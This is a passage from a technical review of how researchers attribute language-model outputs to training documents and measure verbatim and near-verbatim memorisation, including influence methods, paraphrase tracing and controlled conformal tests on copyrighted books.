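BM25 fell from first place to fourth when shared words no longer revealed the answer. Representation similarity and the length-adjusted gradient product found almost the same share of the altered examples, but removing the examples chosen by the gradient product eliminated nearly all the false answers, while removing those chosen by representation similarity left a fifth of them. Finding the labelled sources is therefore different from finding the documents that affect the model's output, even in a benchmark designed to make the two coincide.

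The older benchmark provides an even clearer example, as LESS found only 3.6% of the labelled sources, but removing its top ten choices and retraining reduced correct answers to 29.3%, compared with 39.3% when BM25's choices were removed. This result supports Chang and colleagues' finding by actually removing the documents.

The retraining figures may overstate the benefit of removing examples. The researchers tested only questions that the first model had answered falsely in all five attempts, so a retrained model could do better on them by chance alone. The published comparison doesn't include removing random examples, which would show how large that effect is. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the size of any single drop. No method was best throughout, but on Llama 3.2 1B the length-adjusted gradient product prevented false answers best and took a tenth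 of EK-FAC's computing time.

These results also don't carry over directly to verbatim reproduction. The source of a copied sentence does share its words, so a keyword or exact search is a sensible way to find candidates, but it doesn't help rank 900 documents that all contain the sentence. Scale is another concern. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, an earlier gradient method, its mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.401 with 300 distracting sentences per fact to 0.001 with 19.6 million candidates.

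### Training on the output instead

DABGO reverses the calculation. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start with the generated text and make two altered copies of the model. Ten training steps make the text more likely in one copy, and ten steps in the opposite direction make it less likely in the other. Both procedures restrict changes to weights that matter for the rest of the training data. The score of a training document z is the difference in its loss between the two copies:

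score(z) = |L(z, θ₋) − L(z, θ₊)|

The reasoning is that if training on a document would change the model's predictions for the output, training on the output should change its predictions for the document. This symmetry is exact up to sign in the influence-function formula, because swapping the two gradients leaves their product unchanged, but it is an assumption over ten training steps.

Berdoz and colleagues trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on literary texts from Project Gutenberg. They then ran a variant of the tail-patch test that takes one training step on all the top documents together and measures the percentage change in the output's probability.

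| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 10 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 1.6 | 8.8 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 57.0 | 75.7 | 103.0 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 8.9 | 61.7 | 56.2 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 29.9 | 127.5 | 215.8 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 77.7 | 98.3 | 355.1 |

DABGO was the best method with ten documents, while BM25 was the best with a single document on Wikipedia, where outputs often reuse the wording of their sources. This variant of the test counts both rises and falls in probability, so a document that made the output less likely would also score well. TrackStar may have done poorly partly because the researchers left out its correction for components that similar questions share.

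Retraining is a more convincing kind of test, but this one was very small. For four outputs of the Gutenberg model, the researchers removed each method's top 20, 50 or 100 training samples, at most 0.6% of the data, and trained the model again from scratch. Removing the samples DABGO chose consistently raised the loss on the outputs more than removing those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. Four outputs from a GPT-2-style model trained on 2 million tokens cannot establish how DABGO would perform on a large model. DABGO also has to run the entire training set through both altered models for every output, which Berdoz and colleagues consider impractical at industrial scale.

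### Do the methods name the same documents?

If two sound methods measured the same thing, they should broadly agree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods in four families:

- **Gradients:** raw, divided by length, adjusted for the optimiser, or adjusted with an approximate Hessian.
- **Internal states:** the last token's hidden state, the average hidden state, or a summary of the attention patterns.
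- **Embeddings:** similarity in meaning according to either of two separate models.
- **Word overlap:** BM25 and two simpler measures.

Researchers fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five tasks, including mathematics, coding and reading comprehension. They compared attribution methods on 1,000 random training documents for each of the 35 combinations of model and task. In one comparison, the Spearman's rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

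A second comparison tested how often one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method ranked higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for methods in the same family. For methods from different families, it exceeded 0.65 only when a word-overlap method was paired with an embedding method. Methods in the same family did not always agree, and accuracy between the optimiser-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted gradients fell to 0.56 on general instruction data.

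This comparison is lenient because it fits a separate weight for each test item, and the weight can be negative. A method that ranked every document in reverse order would therefore count as a perfect predictor. This may help explain why simple gradient methods predicted the Hessian-based method's choices well even though their rank correlation with it was negligible.

Schoenegger and Roth grouped the methods by similarity and found that the groupings were stable across models and tasks, with an average correlation of 0.71 when they measured similarity by rank correlation and 0.79 when they used the pairwise test. But the groupings based on rank correlation had a correlation of only 0.05 with groupings based on how the methods represent documents, so methods that are similar by one measure may not be similar by the other.

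The study does not show which family of methods is right, because it did not include retraining the model without a given document. It covers fine-tuning data, where much of the similarity lies in the form of a question or an answer, and the families might agree more on memorised passages. Anyone who claims that a particular page caused the *Gatsby* sentence should still name the method they used, because a method from another family could well have picked a different page. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make.

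### Following a passage through training

All of these scores compress a long training run into one number per document. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* splits the run into steps and asks what each contributed. At step s, the change in the loss on passage x is exactly

L(x, θ_{s+1}) − L(x, θ_s) = Σ_z I_z + I_momentum + I_decay

The sum covers every training sequence z in that step. The other terms come from momentum, which carries over part of earlier updates, and from weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly. The contribution of a sequence is

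I_z = −‖Φ‖ × ‖u_z‖ × cos(Φ, u_z)

Φ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones. Its length measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights. The vector u_z is the part of the update due to z. The cosine measures how closely the directions of Φ and u_z agree. If it is positive, training on z lowers the loss on the passage. Ordinary gradient tracing uses the gradient at one end of the path, so its result is approximate.

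The researchers applied this to Pythia models, with the same distinction between recited and recollected sequences that Prashanth and colleagues drew. They first measured self-alignment, the cosine between a passage and an update from the passage itself. One might expect it to be close to 1, but the optimiser rescales every weight's gradient separately, which changes the direction. For Pythia 1B, the averages through most of training were as follows:

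| Group | Copies in training data | Self-alignment | Alignment with other training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | More than five | 0.3 to 0.4 | Increasingly negative |
| Recollected | Up to five | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Controls, not reproduced | Same two ranges | About 0.18 | Near zero |

Each exposure to a recited sequence thus moves the weights more directly towards reproducing it. But training on other text pushes them the opposite way, mostly in the lowest layers, and so does weight decay. The researchers infer that recited sequences need many copies because the model would otherwise forget them, while recollected sequences are stored where training on other text seldom changes the weights.

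Two checks support the decomposition. A simple classifier using the decomposition's measurements and the loss identified memorised sequences with 90.6% accuracy after 10,000 training steps, compared with 84.4% using the loss alone. Zeroing a very small set of high-scoring weights also stopped the model from reciting the sampled sequences, with little effect on the controls, although suppressing recall does not prove that those weights held the text.

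The figures come from simulated updates on 32 sequences per group. The researchers inserted the sequences into a batch of training data and calculated a single update from saved checkpoints. The alignments therefore show what an exposure would have done at that point rather than what the real exposures did. Pythia's developers did not publish the optimiser state, so the researchers left out the momentum term and estimated the rescaling. The equation is exact when every detail of a step is known, but it is only approximate when applied to Pythia. The account of forgetting is a reasonable hypothesis that a training run with controlled exposures could test.

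### A hundred copies of the same passage

The counterfactual question has an awkward answer when the training data contain many copies of a passage. Suppose that a single weight θ stores the passage, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Each of n copies adds a loss of ½(1 − θ)², and the rest of the data add a combined loss of 5θ², which favours forgetting. Setting the gradient of the total to zero gives

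θ = n / (n + 10)

| Copies | θ after training | Fall after removing one | Fall after removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.026 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.909 | 0.0008 | 0.909 |

With 100 copies, the model has learned the passage almost completely, and removing any one copy makes no practical difference. Leave-one-out would therefore attribute the passage to none of them. The 100 separate effects add up to 0.083, less than a tenth of the copies' combined effect.

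Influence functions have the same problem. At θ = 0.909, the gradient from one copy is −0.091 and the total curvature is 110, so the estimated effect of removing that copy is 0.091 / 110, or 0.0008, which is correct. But the estimate is linear, so the estimated effect of removing all 100 copies is 100 times as large, which is again 0.083 instead of 0.909. This example already uses the exact Hessian, so a better approximation to it would not help.

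Credit therefore has to go to the group of copies. If a total of 0.909 must be divided among identical copies, the Shapley value gives each an equal share of 0.009, about eleven times the effect of removing one. This share divides the credit but does not predict what would happen if one copy were removed. Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that DABGO scores samples one at a time and cannot detect such joint effects. Their own data have a mild form of this problem because they cut the books into overlapping blocks of 256 tokens, each starting 128 tokens after the last. The two neighbours of any removed block therefore still contain all of its text together.

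In practice, the copies appear in documents with different surrounding text, so their scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the passage. A document's gradient adds up the effects of all its tokens. When a method compares only gradient directions, a short post that consists mainly of the *Gatsby* quotation will tend to outrank a long extract from the novel, whose gradient reflects many other sentences. When the model saw each copy could also matter. Gradient tracing gives more credit at checkpoints where the model had not yet learned the sentence, but if memorized text needs continual reinforcement, later copies may have kept the model from forgetting it.

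In a sound test, researchers would search for exact copies of the passage and near-copies with small changes, remove all the documents containing them, and retrain the model. They would also do a second run with the same number of unrelated documents removed, to see how much the result varies when the copies are left in. Suppose 900 documents contain the *Gatsby* sentence or a near-copy of it, and three of them are copies of the novel. If the model can no longer produce the sentence when retrained without those 900, the group was necessary, but the novel may not have been. To find out whether the novel alone would have been enough, researchers would have to put its three copies back and retrain the model again.

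## How far can a reworded passage be traced?

To remove near-copies before retraining a model, researchers need a rule for what counts as a near-copy. A reworded passage may differ from its source by one comma, or share only its plot. The table orders possible rewordings by their distance from the *Gatsby* sentence.

| Change | Example | Methods that still give a usable signal |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | A comma replaces the dash after "Daisy" | Edit distance, near-verbatim probability, exact search on either side of the change |
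| A few words | "Riches" replaces "money" | Edit distance, near-verbatim probability, approximate string search |
| Clause order | The sentence begins with the mess and ends with the money | Keyword search, exact search for short phrases, embedding search |
| Full paraphrase | Tom and Daisy wrecked whatever they touched and left the repairs to others | Embedding search, keyword search if names survive, influence estimates |
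| Translation | A French version | Embedding search with a multilingual model, influence estimates in large models |
| Plot or idea | A rich couple cause a death and leave town | Comparison of events and characters, expert judgement |

### Counting edits

A program finds the Levenshtein distance by filling in a table. Each entry D(i, j) is the smallest number of edits that turn the first i words of the output into the first j words of the original:

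D(i, j) = min[D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c]

The three options are to delete a word, to insert one, or to pair the two current words. Pairing costs nothing if the words match (c = 0) and one edit if they differ (c = 1). For an output that leaves out "vast", the table is:

| | Nothing | their | vast | carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **their** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
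| **carelessness** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The distance is the bottom right entry, which is 1. Counting mismatches position by position, as in the memorisation score described earlier, gives the Hamming distance instead.

Neither distance handles rearranged clauses well. Turning "money or their vast carelessness" into "their vast carelessness or money" takes four edits, even though both phrases use the same five words. Both distances also ignore meaning, so "careful people" and "thoughtless people" are equally close to "careless people".

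### Adding up the close variants

If any close copy counts as a reproduction, the relevant probability is the total for all of them:

p_near = Σ P(v | prompt), over every v within ε edits of the original

Llama 1 13B gives the exact text of one *Gatsby* passage a probability of 14.3%. Adding the two variants mentioned earlier raises the total to 35.8%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token ending has over a trillion variants with at most two substitutions, not counting insertions and deletions.

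A researcher can avoid listing every variant of a passage by running the prompt many times and counting the outputs within the chosen distance. But if the total probability of such outputs is 1%, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 0.1%, the usual threshold for extraction, Cooper and colleagues estimate that a reliable figure takes about 100,000 runs per passage.

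Their alternative, decoding-constrained beam search, follows only the most probable continuations:

1. Start from the prompt and find the 40 most probable next tokens, with the probabilities that top-40 sampling would give them.
2. Keep the 20 most probable partial continuations.
3. Extend each of them by its own 40 most probable tokens, which gives up to 800 longer continuations, and multiply in the new probabilities.
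4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last token, then keep all 800 and add up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original.

The sum is a lower bound on p_near because every probability in it is exact and any close variant the search dropped could only have increased the total. The search keeps 20 continuations at a time, so it takes about as much computation as 20 random runs. For one *Gatsby* passage with Llama 2 7B, the sum was about 1%, which was 89.4% of the average estimate from 10,000 random runs.

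The search works well on memorised text because a 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% can contain at most two tokens from outside the model's top ten. The search usually keeps such continuations, but it can drop one whose early tokens are unlikely, so a result of zero does not prove that the model cannot produce a near-copy.

A refinement is to discard continuations that can no longer finish within five edits. With Hamming distance, the program can discard a continuation at the sixth mismatch. With Levenshtein distance, a later insertion or deletion may realign the texts, so the program keeps the current row of the edit table and discards a continuation only when every entry in that row exceeds five.

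For the Llama 1 13B passage, the search finds a total probability of at least 71.6%, five times that of the exact text. It also finds passages that exact matching misses. With Llama 2 7B, 76 *Gatsby* passages pass the 0.1% threshold only when near-copies are counted. With Llama 2 70B there are 1,606, and their average near-verbatim probability is 8.6%. In 1,289 of them, the exact text has a probability of zero because top-40 sampling excludes at least one of its tokens. The difference can be as small as an added space after the dash in "money—that", in a passage with a near-verbatim probability of 77.7%.

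Cooper and colleagues suggest that such variants may come from different editions of the novel in the training data, or from the model's general knowledge of how spelling and punctuation vary. They did not test either explanation.

### Altered copies in the training data

If the training data contain several editions of a text, each may help the model memorise the others. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured this effect in *The mosaic memory of large language models* using fuzzy duplicates, which are copies with some tokens replaced, inserted or moved. They generated 100-token passages and continued training four models of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters on data that included some of these passages and altered copies of them.

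They then tested how well the model's probabilities separated the passages in its training data from those they had left out, and worked out how many exact copies would have given the same separation. Dividing that number by the number of altered copies gives the exact duplicate equivalent, ρ. An altered copy with a ρ of 0.5 contributes half as much to memorisation as an exact one. The table gives results for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

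| Alteration | ρ |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| Blocks of 10 shuffled until half of all token pairs change order | 0.44 |
| 15 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
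| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Some of this comes from the pieces alone, since blocks of 20 tokens scattered separately through the training data had a ρ of 0.48. But copies with inserted tokens had higher values, which shows that the model also learned how the pieces fit together.

Shared wording mattered more than shared meaning. Copies with fifteen random replacements contributed more than any of the paraphrases, even though that many replacements badly distort a passage's meaning. Among the paraphrases, those that kept the most four-token runs from the original contributed the most. The models were small, and Shilov and colleagues caution that larger ones trained from scratch may depend more on meaning.

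Fuzzy duplicates are common in real training data. The researchers took 100 passages that each had about 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens. They estimated that an average passage also had 4,000 altered copies within 14 edits, and more than 20,000 within 50 edits. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes in which only the name and a few details differ. The researchers extrapolated these figures from 5% of the collection, and passages with so many exact copies are not typical.

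The finding also affects older studies of memorisation. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that almost 30% of the duplicated sequences they collected from the Pile had at least one further copy with no more than four tokens replaced. A passage with few exact copies may therefore have been reinforced much more than that count suggests.

### Searching for reworded sources

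Approximate string search can find many of these copies. SoftMatcha 2, by Yoneda and colleagues, represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that words with related meanings have similar vectors. It compares a query with the corpus word by word, and the least similar pair affects the score most. For example, "gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" have a similarity of 0.85, which gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a combined score of 0.62. Leaving out a word such as "the" lowers the score less than leaving out a rarer one.

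SoftMatcha 2 builds its list of possible matches one word at a time and drops any opening sequence that does not occur in the corpus, which keeps the number of combinations manageable. It can match "riches" with "money", but it depends on word order, so it will have trouble matching rearranged clauses. BM25 ignores word order, so it can find a rearranged sentence, but not one whose rare words have been replaced by synonyms.

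Embedding search uses a neural network to turn each passage into a single vector, then returns the documents whose vectors point in the most similar direction. In *LMLineage* (2026), replacing 75% of a text's tokens at random reduced word-overlap scores from 1.00 to 0.26, but embedding similarity only to 0.95. The paper treats this as an advantage, but a text with three quarters of its tokens replaced has lost most of its meaning, so a score of 0.95 is informative only if unrelated texts score much lower.

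Real rewordings provide better evidence. Augustine's *De Trinitate* often quotes the Bible inexactly, and *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) describes using Passim, a program that matches runs of words, to find the original verses. With its default runs of 25 words, Passim made few false matches but missed many quotations. Runs of five words worked much better, though not as well as sentence embeddings.

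Combining the two kinds of search gave the best results for text reworded by language models. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to find the sources of 200 generated scientific papers. Language models had merged two to four real articles into each paper, and entrants had to pick out those articles from a collection of 100,000.

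| Search method | Sources found in the top ten | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 and embeddings, sentence by sentence | 85.4% | 0.976 |
| BM25 alone, paragraph by paragraph | 63.0% | 0.935 |
| BM25 and E5 embeddings | 61.2% | 0.876 |
| E5 embeddings alone | 43.3% | 0.647 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they come from the same team, and adding keyword search helped considerably. Scientific terms often survive rewording, as do numbers, which Greiner-Petter and colleagues say language models rarely change when they paraphrase. The winning team also got better results from searching one sentence at a time than from using longer passages, probably because each sentence tends to draw on a single source. The scores may be higher than they would be in practice, since the organisers preferred generated papers that still had recoverable traces of their sources.

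A document that resembles a model's answer may not be its source. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and variants of them, then asked questions about the invented facts. Some variants were paraphrases, which counted as correct sources. Others kept the topic, the names and much of the wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. Averaged over all the models and five ways of asking, the best of eleven standard search methods put a correct source in its top ten 37.3% of the time, while a ranking model trained to reject the misleading variants reached 52.2%.

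Because of such false matches, some researchers use embeddings only to find candidates. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes a search of the Olmo 3 training data for reworded test questions, in which a language model judged a sample of the closest matches. For one set of logic puzzles, the search found many exact duplicates and a few reworded ones, but most of the other close matches were easier puzzles of the same type.

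### Influence estimates on paraphrases and translations

Several studies have tested influence estimates on reworded text. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite training documents to different degrees, then used each method to rank about 320,000 documents by their estimated value for predicting the rewritten text. In-Run Data Shapley estimates this value by tracing gradients at every training step. The table gives the original document's average rank for a small GPT-2 model.

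| New text | In-Run Data Shapley | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32.3 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic | 145.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

Keyword search was still the best way to find the source of a heavily paraphrased passage. The influence methods did much better only on texts with a similar topic, such as a story about a violinist paired with an encyclopedia entry about a band. The paper concludes that the entry can contribute significantly to such a story. But a high rank shows only that the entry was more useful than most documents for predicting the story, not how much less likely the story would have been without it.

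Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, ran a test closer to the situation of someone trying to explain a model's output. They had GPT-4o mini reword 988 questions and answers from the fine-tuning data of a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They then compared the gradient of each reworded example with those of five candidates, including the original. The original had the most similar gradient 99.3% of the time.

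When the fine-tuned model wrote its own answer to the reworded question, the method's accuracy fell to 21.8%, compared with 20% for guessing. The method may have failed to find the source, or the model may have drawn its answer from other documents. The test can't distinguish these explanations because nobody knows which documents produced the new answers. Success on deliberate paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a model's own writing.

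Translation removes nearly all the shared words, so any remaining influence must come mostly from meaning. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of 1,000 English texts with those of their Chinese, French and German translations. In weaker models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts, but in stronger models they were clearly more alike.

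Grosse and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they translated two outputs into Korean and Turkish. In an 810-million-parameter model, the English training sequences that most influenced the original outputs had almost no influence on the translations, but this influence grew with model size up to 52 billion parameters. Influence estimates for a translated passage are therefore more credible in a large model, though neither study checked them by retraining a model without the source.

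*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between support and influence that the TrackStar study reported. The researchers trained one model with the texts that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction and one without them, to confirm that the model learned the property from those texts. They then ranked the training examples with three influence methods. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or construction. When the output is a paraphrase, a training example could likewise score high because it shares the paraphrase's topic or style rather than because it contains the particular passage.

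### Same story, different words

A story may also draw on a novel without containing any sentence that matches it, even in translation. In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) measured how often models reuse the events and characters of copyrighted novels. They gave each model the opening of a story based on an event in one of 118 novels and asked it to write an original story. For each novel, one language model extracted about 20 key events from a study guide's summary, and another checked which of them appeared in the new story. A story counted as copying events if it shared more than five of them. The threshold for copying characters was three names, excluding any in the prompt.

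A separate test measured near-exact copying. Each model received 200 words from one of 16 novels, and its continuation counted as a copy only if it matched the next 50 words almost completely.

| Model | Near-exact text | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, with exact word runs blocked | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
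| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The columns use different prompts and thresholds, so their values are not directly comparable. In the third row, blocking runs of copied words nearly eliminated near-exact text but left the copying of events and characters almost unchanged. A filter or search that compares only wording will miss copied events and characters.

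The event figures are approximate. When people reviewed a sample, about a third of the events the automatic check reported were not in the stories. A reused plot also may not come from the novel's text, since the model could have learned it from a review, a film synopsis or the study guide itself.

Expert readers can recognise borrowed ideas that software misses. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts looked for earlier work resembling 50 research documents written by language models. They judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed significantly from it. Automated plagiarism detectors did poorly at catching ideas that a model had deliberately plagiarised. The experts' judgements show that the documents resemble earlier work, but not that the model had trained on that work or used it.

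### Why certainty falls with distance

A close match is strong evidence when the model would be very unlikely to produce the text without the source. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model trained on *Gatsby* completes the "careless people" sentence exactly 35% of the time, and a model that has never seen it does so once in a billion attempts. The exact ending is 350 million times as likely from the first model. If a general remark about rich people leaving their mess to others has a probability of 2% from the first model and 1% from the second, the ratio is only 2, and independent wording is a serious possibility.

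The number of candidate sources also grows. In a 1930 copyright case quoted by Chen and colleagues, a US court wrote that "a great number of patterns of increasing generality will fit equally well" as a reader leaves out more of a work's incidents. The exact *Gatsby* sentence can be traced to the novel and to pages that quote it, but the idea it expresses could come from reviews, essays, other novels or news reports about careless rich people, and the wording gives no reason to favour one over another.

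Reworded passages are harder to trace in larger training collections. Kazdan and colleagues turned 192 million web documents into embeddings and measured how close each was to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. Neighbours became closer as the samples grew, and above about 10 million documents they did so faster than expected from the trend in smaller samples. In a collection of billions of documents, the closest match to a paraphrase may be only slightly closer than many others.

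An unusual detail can make the source of a paraphrase more certain. If the paraphrase repeats a wrong date or an invented name that occurs in only one document and its copies, that document is a much more likely source than others on the same subject, even if the others share more words with the paraphrase.

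## When is a reproduced passage evidence of memorisation?

A reproduced passage is evidence of memorisation only if the model would have been much less likely to produce it without seeing it in training. Success with a "repeat after me" prompt does not meet this condition, because the model can copy the passage from the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper et al., 2026) reports that OLMo 2 32B Instruct repeated 70.1% of the texts it had seen in training and 70.6% of those it had not. A researcher who tested only the texts seen in training could mistake this copying for extraction.

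Adversarial compression is prone to a less obvious version of this error. The method searches for any prompt, even gibberish, that makes a model output a given text, and counts the text as memorised if the prompt has fewer tokens than the text. With a slightly relaxed rule for success, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which Llama 2 13B had probably seen many times. They also found a 22-token prompt, containing several words of the target text, for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. Llama 2 13B may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but the method's success is not evidence that it did, because the method also succeeded on a remark the model could not have memorised.

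### The matched comparison

The remedy is to run the same procedure on matched controls. The researcher should select these in the same way as the passage under test, with the same kind of source, format and length. The model, decoding scheme, rule for choosing prompts and score must also be the same for both. The score is usually the probability of the passage given the text before it.

Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a conformal test, which ranks the passage's score among those of the controls. For a passage s and N controls W₁ to W_N, the p-value is

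p(s) = (1 + number of controls with score(W_i) ≥ score(s)) / (N + 1)

Suppose there are 99 controls. If none of them scores as high as the passage, p is 1/100, or 0.01. If four do, p is 5/100, or 0.05.

The formula works because an unseen passage, chosen in the same way as the controls, would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, a property called exchangeability. It would come first by luck 1 time in 100, and in the top five 5 times in 100. The test needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed, and it counts ties against the passage. With the "repeat after me" prompt, where a success scores 1 and a failure 0, about 70 of the 99 controls would tie with a correctly repeated passage, so p would be about 0.71.

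The number of controls limits how strong a claim can be. With 99 controls, p cannot fall below 0.01, however high the passage scores, and a claim at the 0.1% level needs at least 999 controls. A p-value of 0.01 means that the test would flag 1% of comparable unseen passages, not that the passage has a 99% chance of being memorised.

A researcher can also use the controls to set a threshold in advance. With 5,000 controls and a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, a passage has to exceed the fifth-highest control score.

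### Short and long endings

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the model's training data ends. The controls were 5,000 passages from articles dated 2024. Each prompt was 50 tokens long, and the model had to supply the next 10 or 50 tokens.

| Result | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
|---|---|---|
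| Seen passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor for greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Seen passages above that threshold, minus false positives | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the same test flags unseen passages. For 10-token endings, it is about a quarter of the rate for seen passages, so a study without controls would overstate memorisation considerably. Comparing the two rates does not show which of the reproduced endings the model had memorised. At 50 tokens, the floor comes from the only control that the model reproduced, which contained text from before the cutoff.

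The last two rows use the probability of each ending instead of a single greedy attempt. Many unseen 10-token endings are so easy to guess that a seen one stands out only if it is almost certain. Unseen 50-token endings almost never have a high probability, so a seen one can stand out at a probability of about one in 100,000, or roughly 79% per token. Longer endings therefore reveal more memorisation, although the model reproduces them less often. Greedy decoding is of little use as a test for endings of one to three tokens, because the floor is about 22% even at three tokens.

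A recent dispute over evidence for copyright cases centres on short matches. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuning lets users extract large parts of copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the measurement is invalid because it counts matches far shorter than the usual standard, uses prompts that may leak the text, and has no controls. According to Cooper and colleagues, the measurement counts runs as short as five words, and each prompt is a detailed plot summary of the excerpt. The original study removed five-word runs that also occurred in the prompt, but a model could still assemble a short match from words scattered through the summary.

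These objections mean that nobody can tell how much of the reported overlap is due to memorisation until someone runs the same procedure on books the models have never seen. The models may still have memorised the books. Cooper wrote the note after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the study in court.

### How much of a book has a model memorised?

The conformal test does not apply to a single book, because a single book is not a random sample from a population. Cooper and colleagues instead paired each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data with a book that the same author published after the model's cutoff. They scored every 50-token ending in both books with Llama 3.1 70B. They set the threshold at the highest score in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten. Coverage is again the share of the older book that lies inside endings scoring above the threshold.

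| Book in the training data | Control book | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Almost none |

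A 50-token ending with a probability of 10⁻²¹ has an average probability of about 38% per token, so these thresholds are less lenient than they look. No ending from the new prose in *The Secret of Secrets* had a higher probability than that. The researchers first had to remove quotations from the control books, because a famous quotation would have raised the threshold. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

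The procedure does not produce high coverage for every older book. *Killer Instinct* was in the training data, yet only one of its endings scored above the threshold. However, each threshold depends on the best-predicted passage in one control book, and the thresholds for two of the pairs differ by a factor of a million. They do not guarantee a particular false-positive rate. Coverage well above the threshold is stronger evidence than coverage just above it, and for the first three books most of the coverage remains when the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

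### Memorised text that nobody can extract

Most of the text that clears these thresholds would never appear in practice. An ending with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractably memorised only if its score clears the threshold set by the controls and a fixed procedure can produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

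With a budget of 100,000 attempts per passage, an ending needs a probability of about 0.00003 to count as extractable. By that threshold, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable verbatim, compared with the 68.5% that shows signs of memorisation. Allowing up to five edits raises the extractable share to 18.7%, which is a lower bound from the beam search.

The computation needed to recover text also depends on the search method. Using about as much computation as 20 random attempts per passage, the beam search recovered 10.4% of the book exactly and 17.1% within five edits, including a small amount of text that would take more than 100,000 random attempts to recover.

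We can judge whether a model has stored a passage by how far the passage's probability exceeds that of comparable unseen text, but whether a user could obtain the passage depends on its absolute probability.

### Can a model complete text it has never seen?

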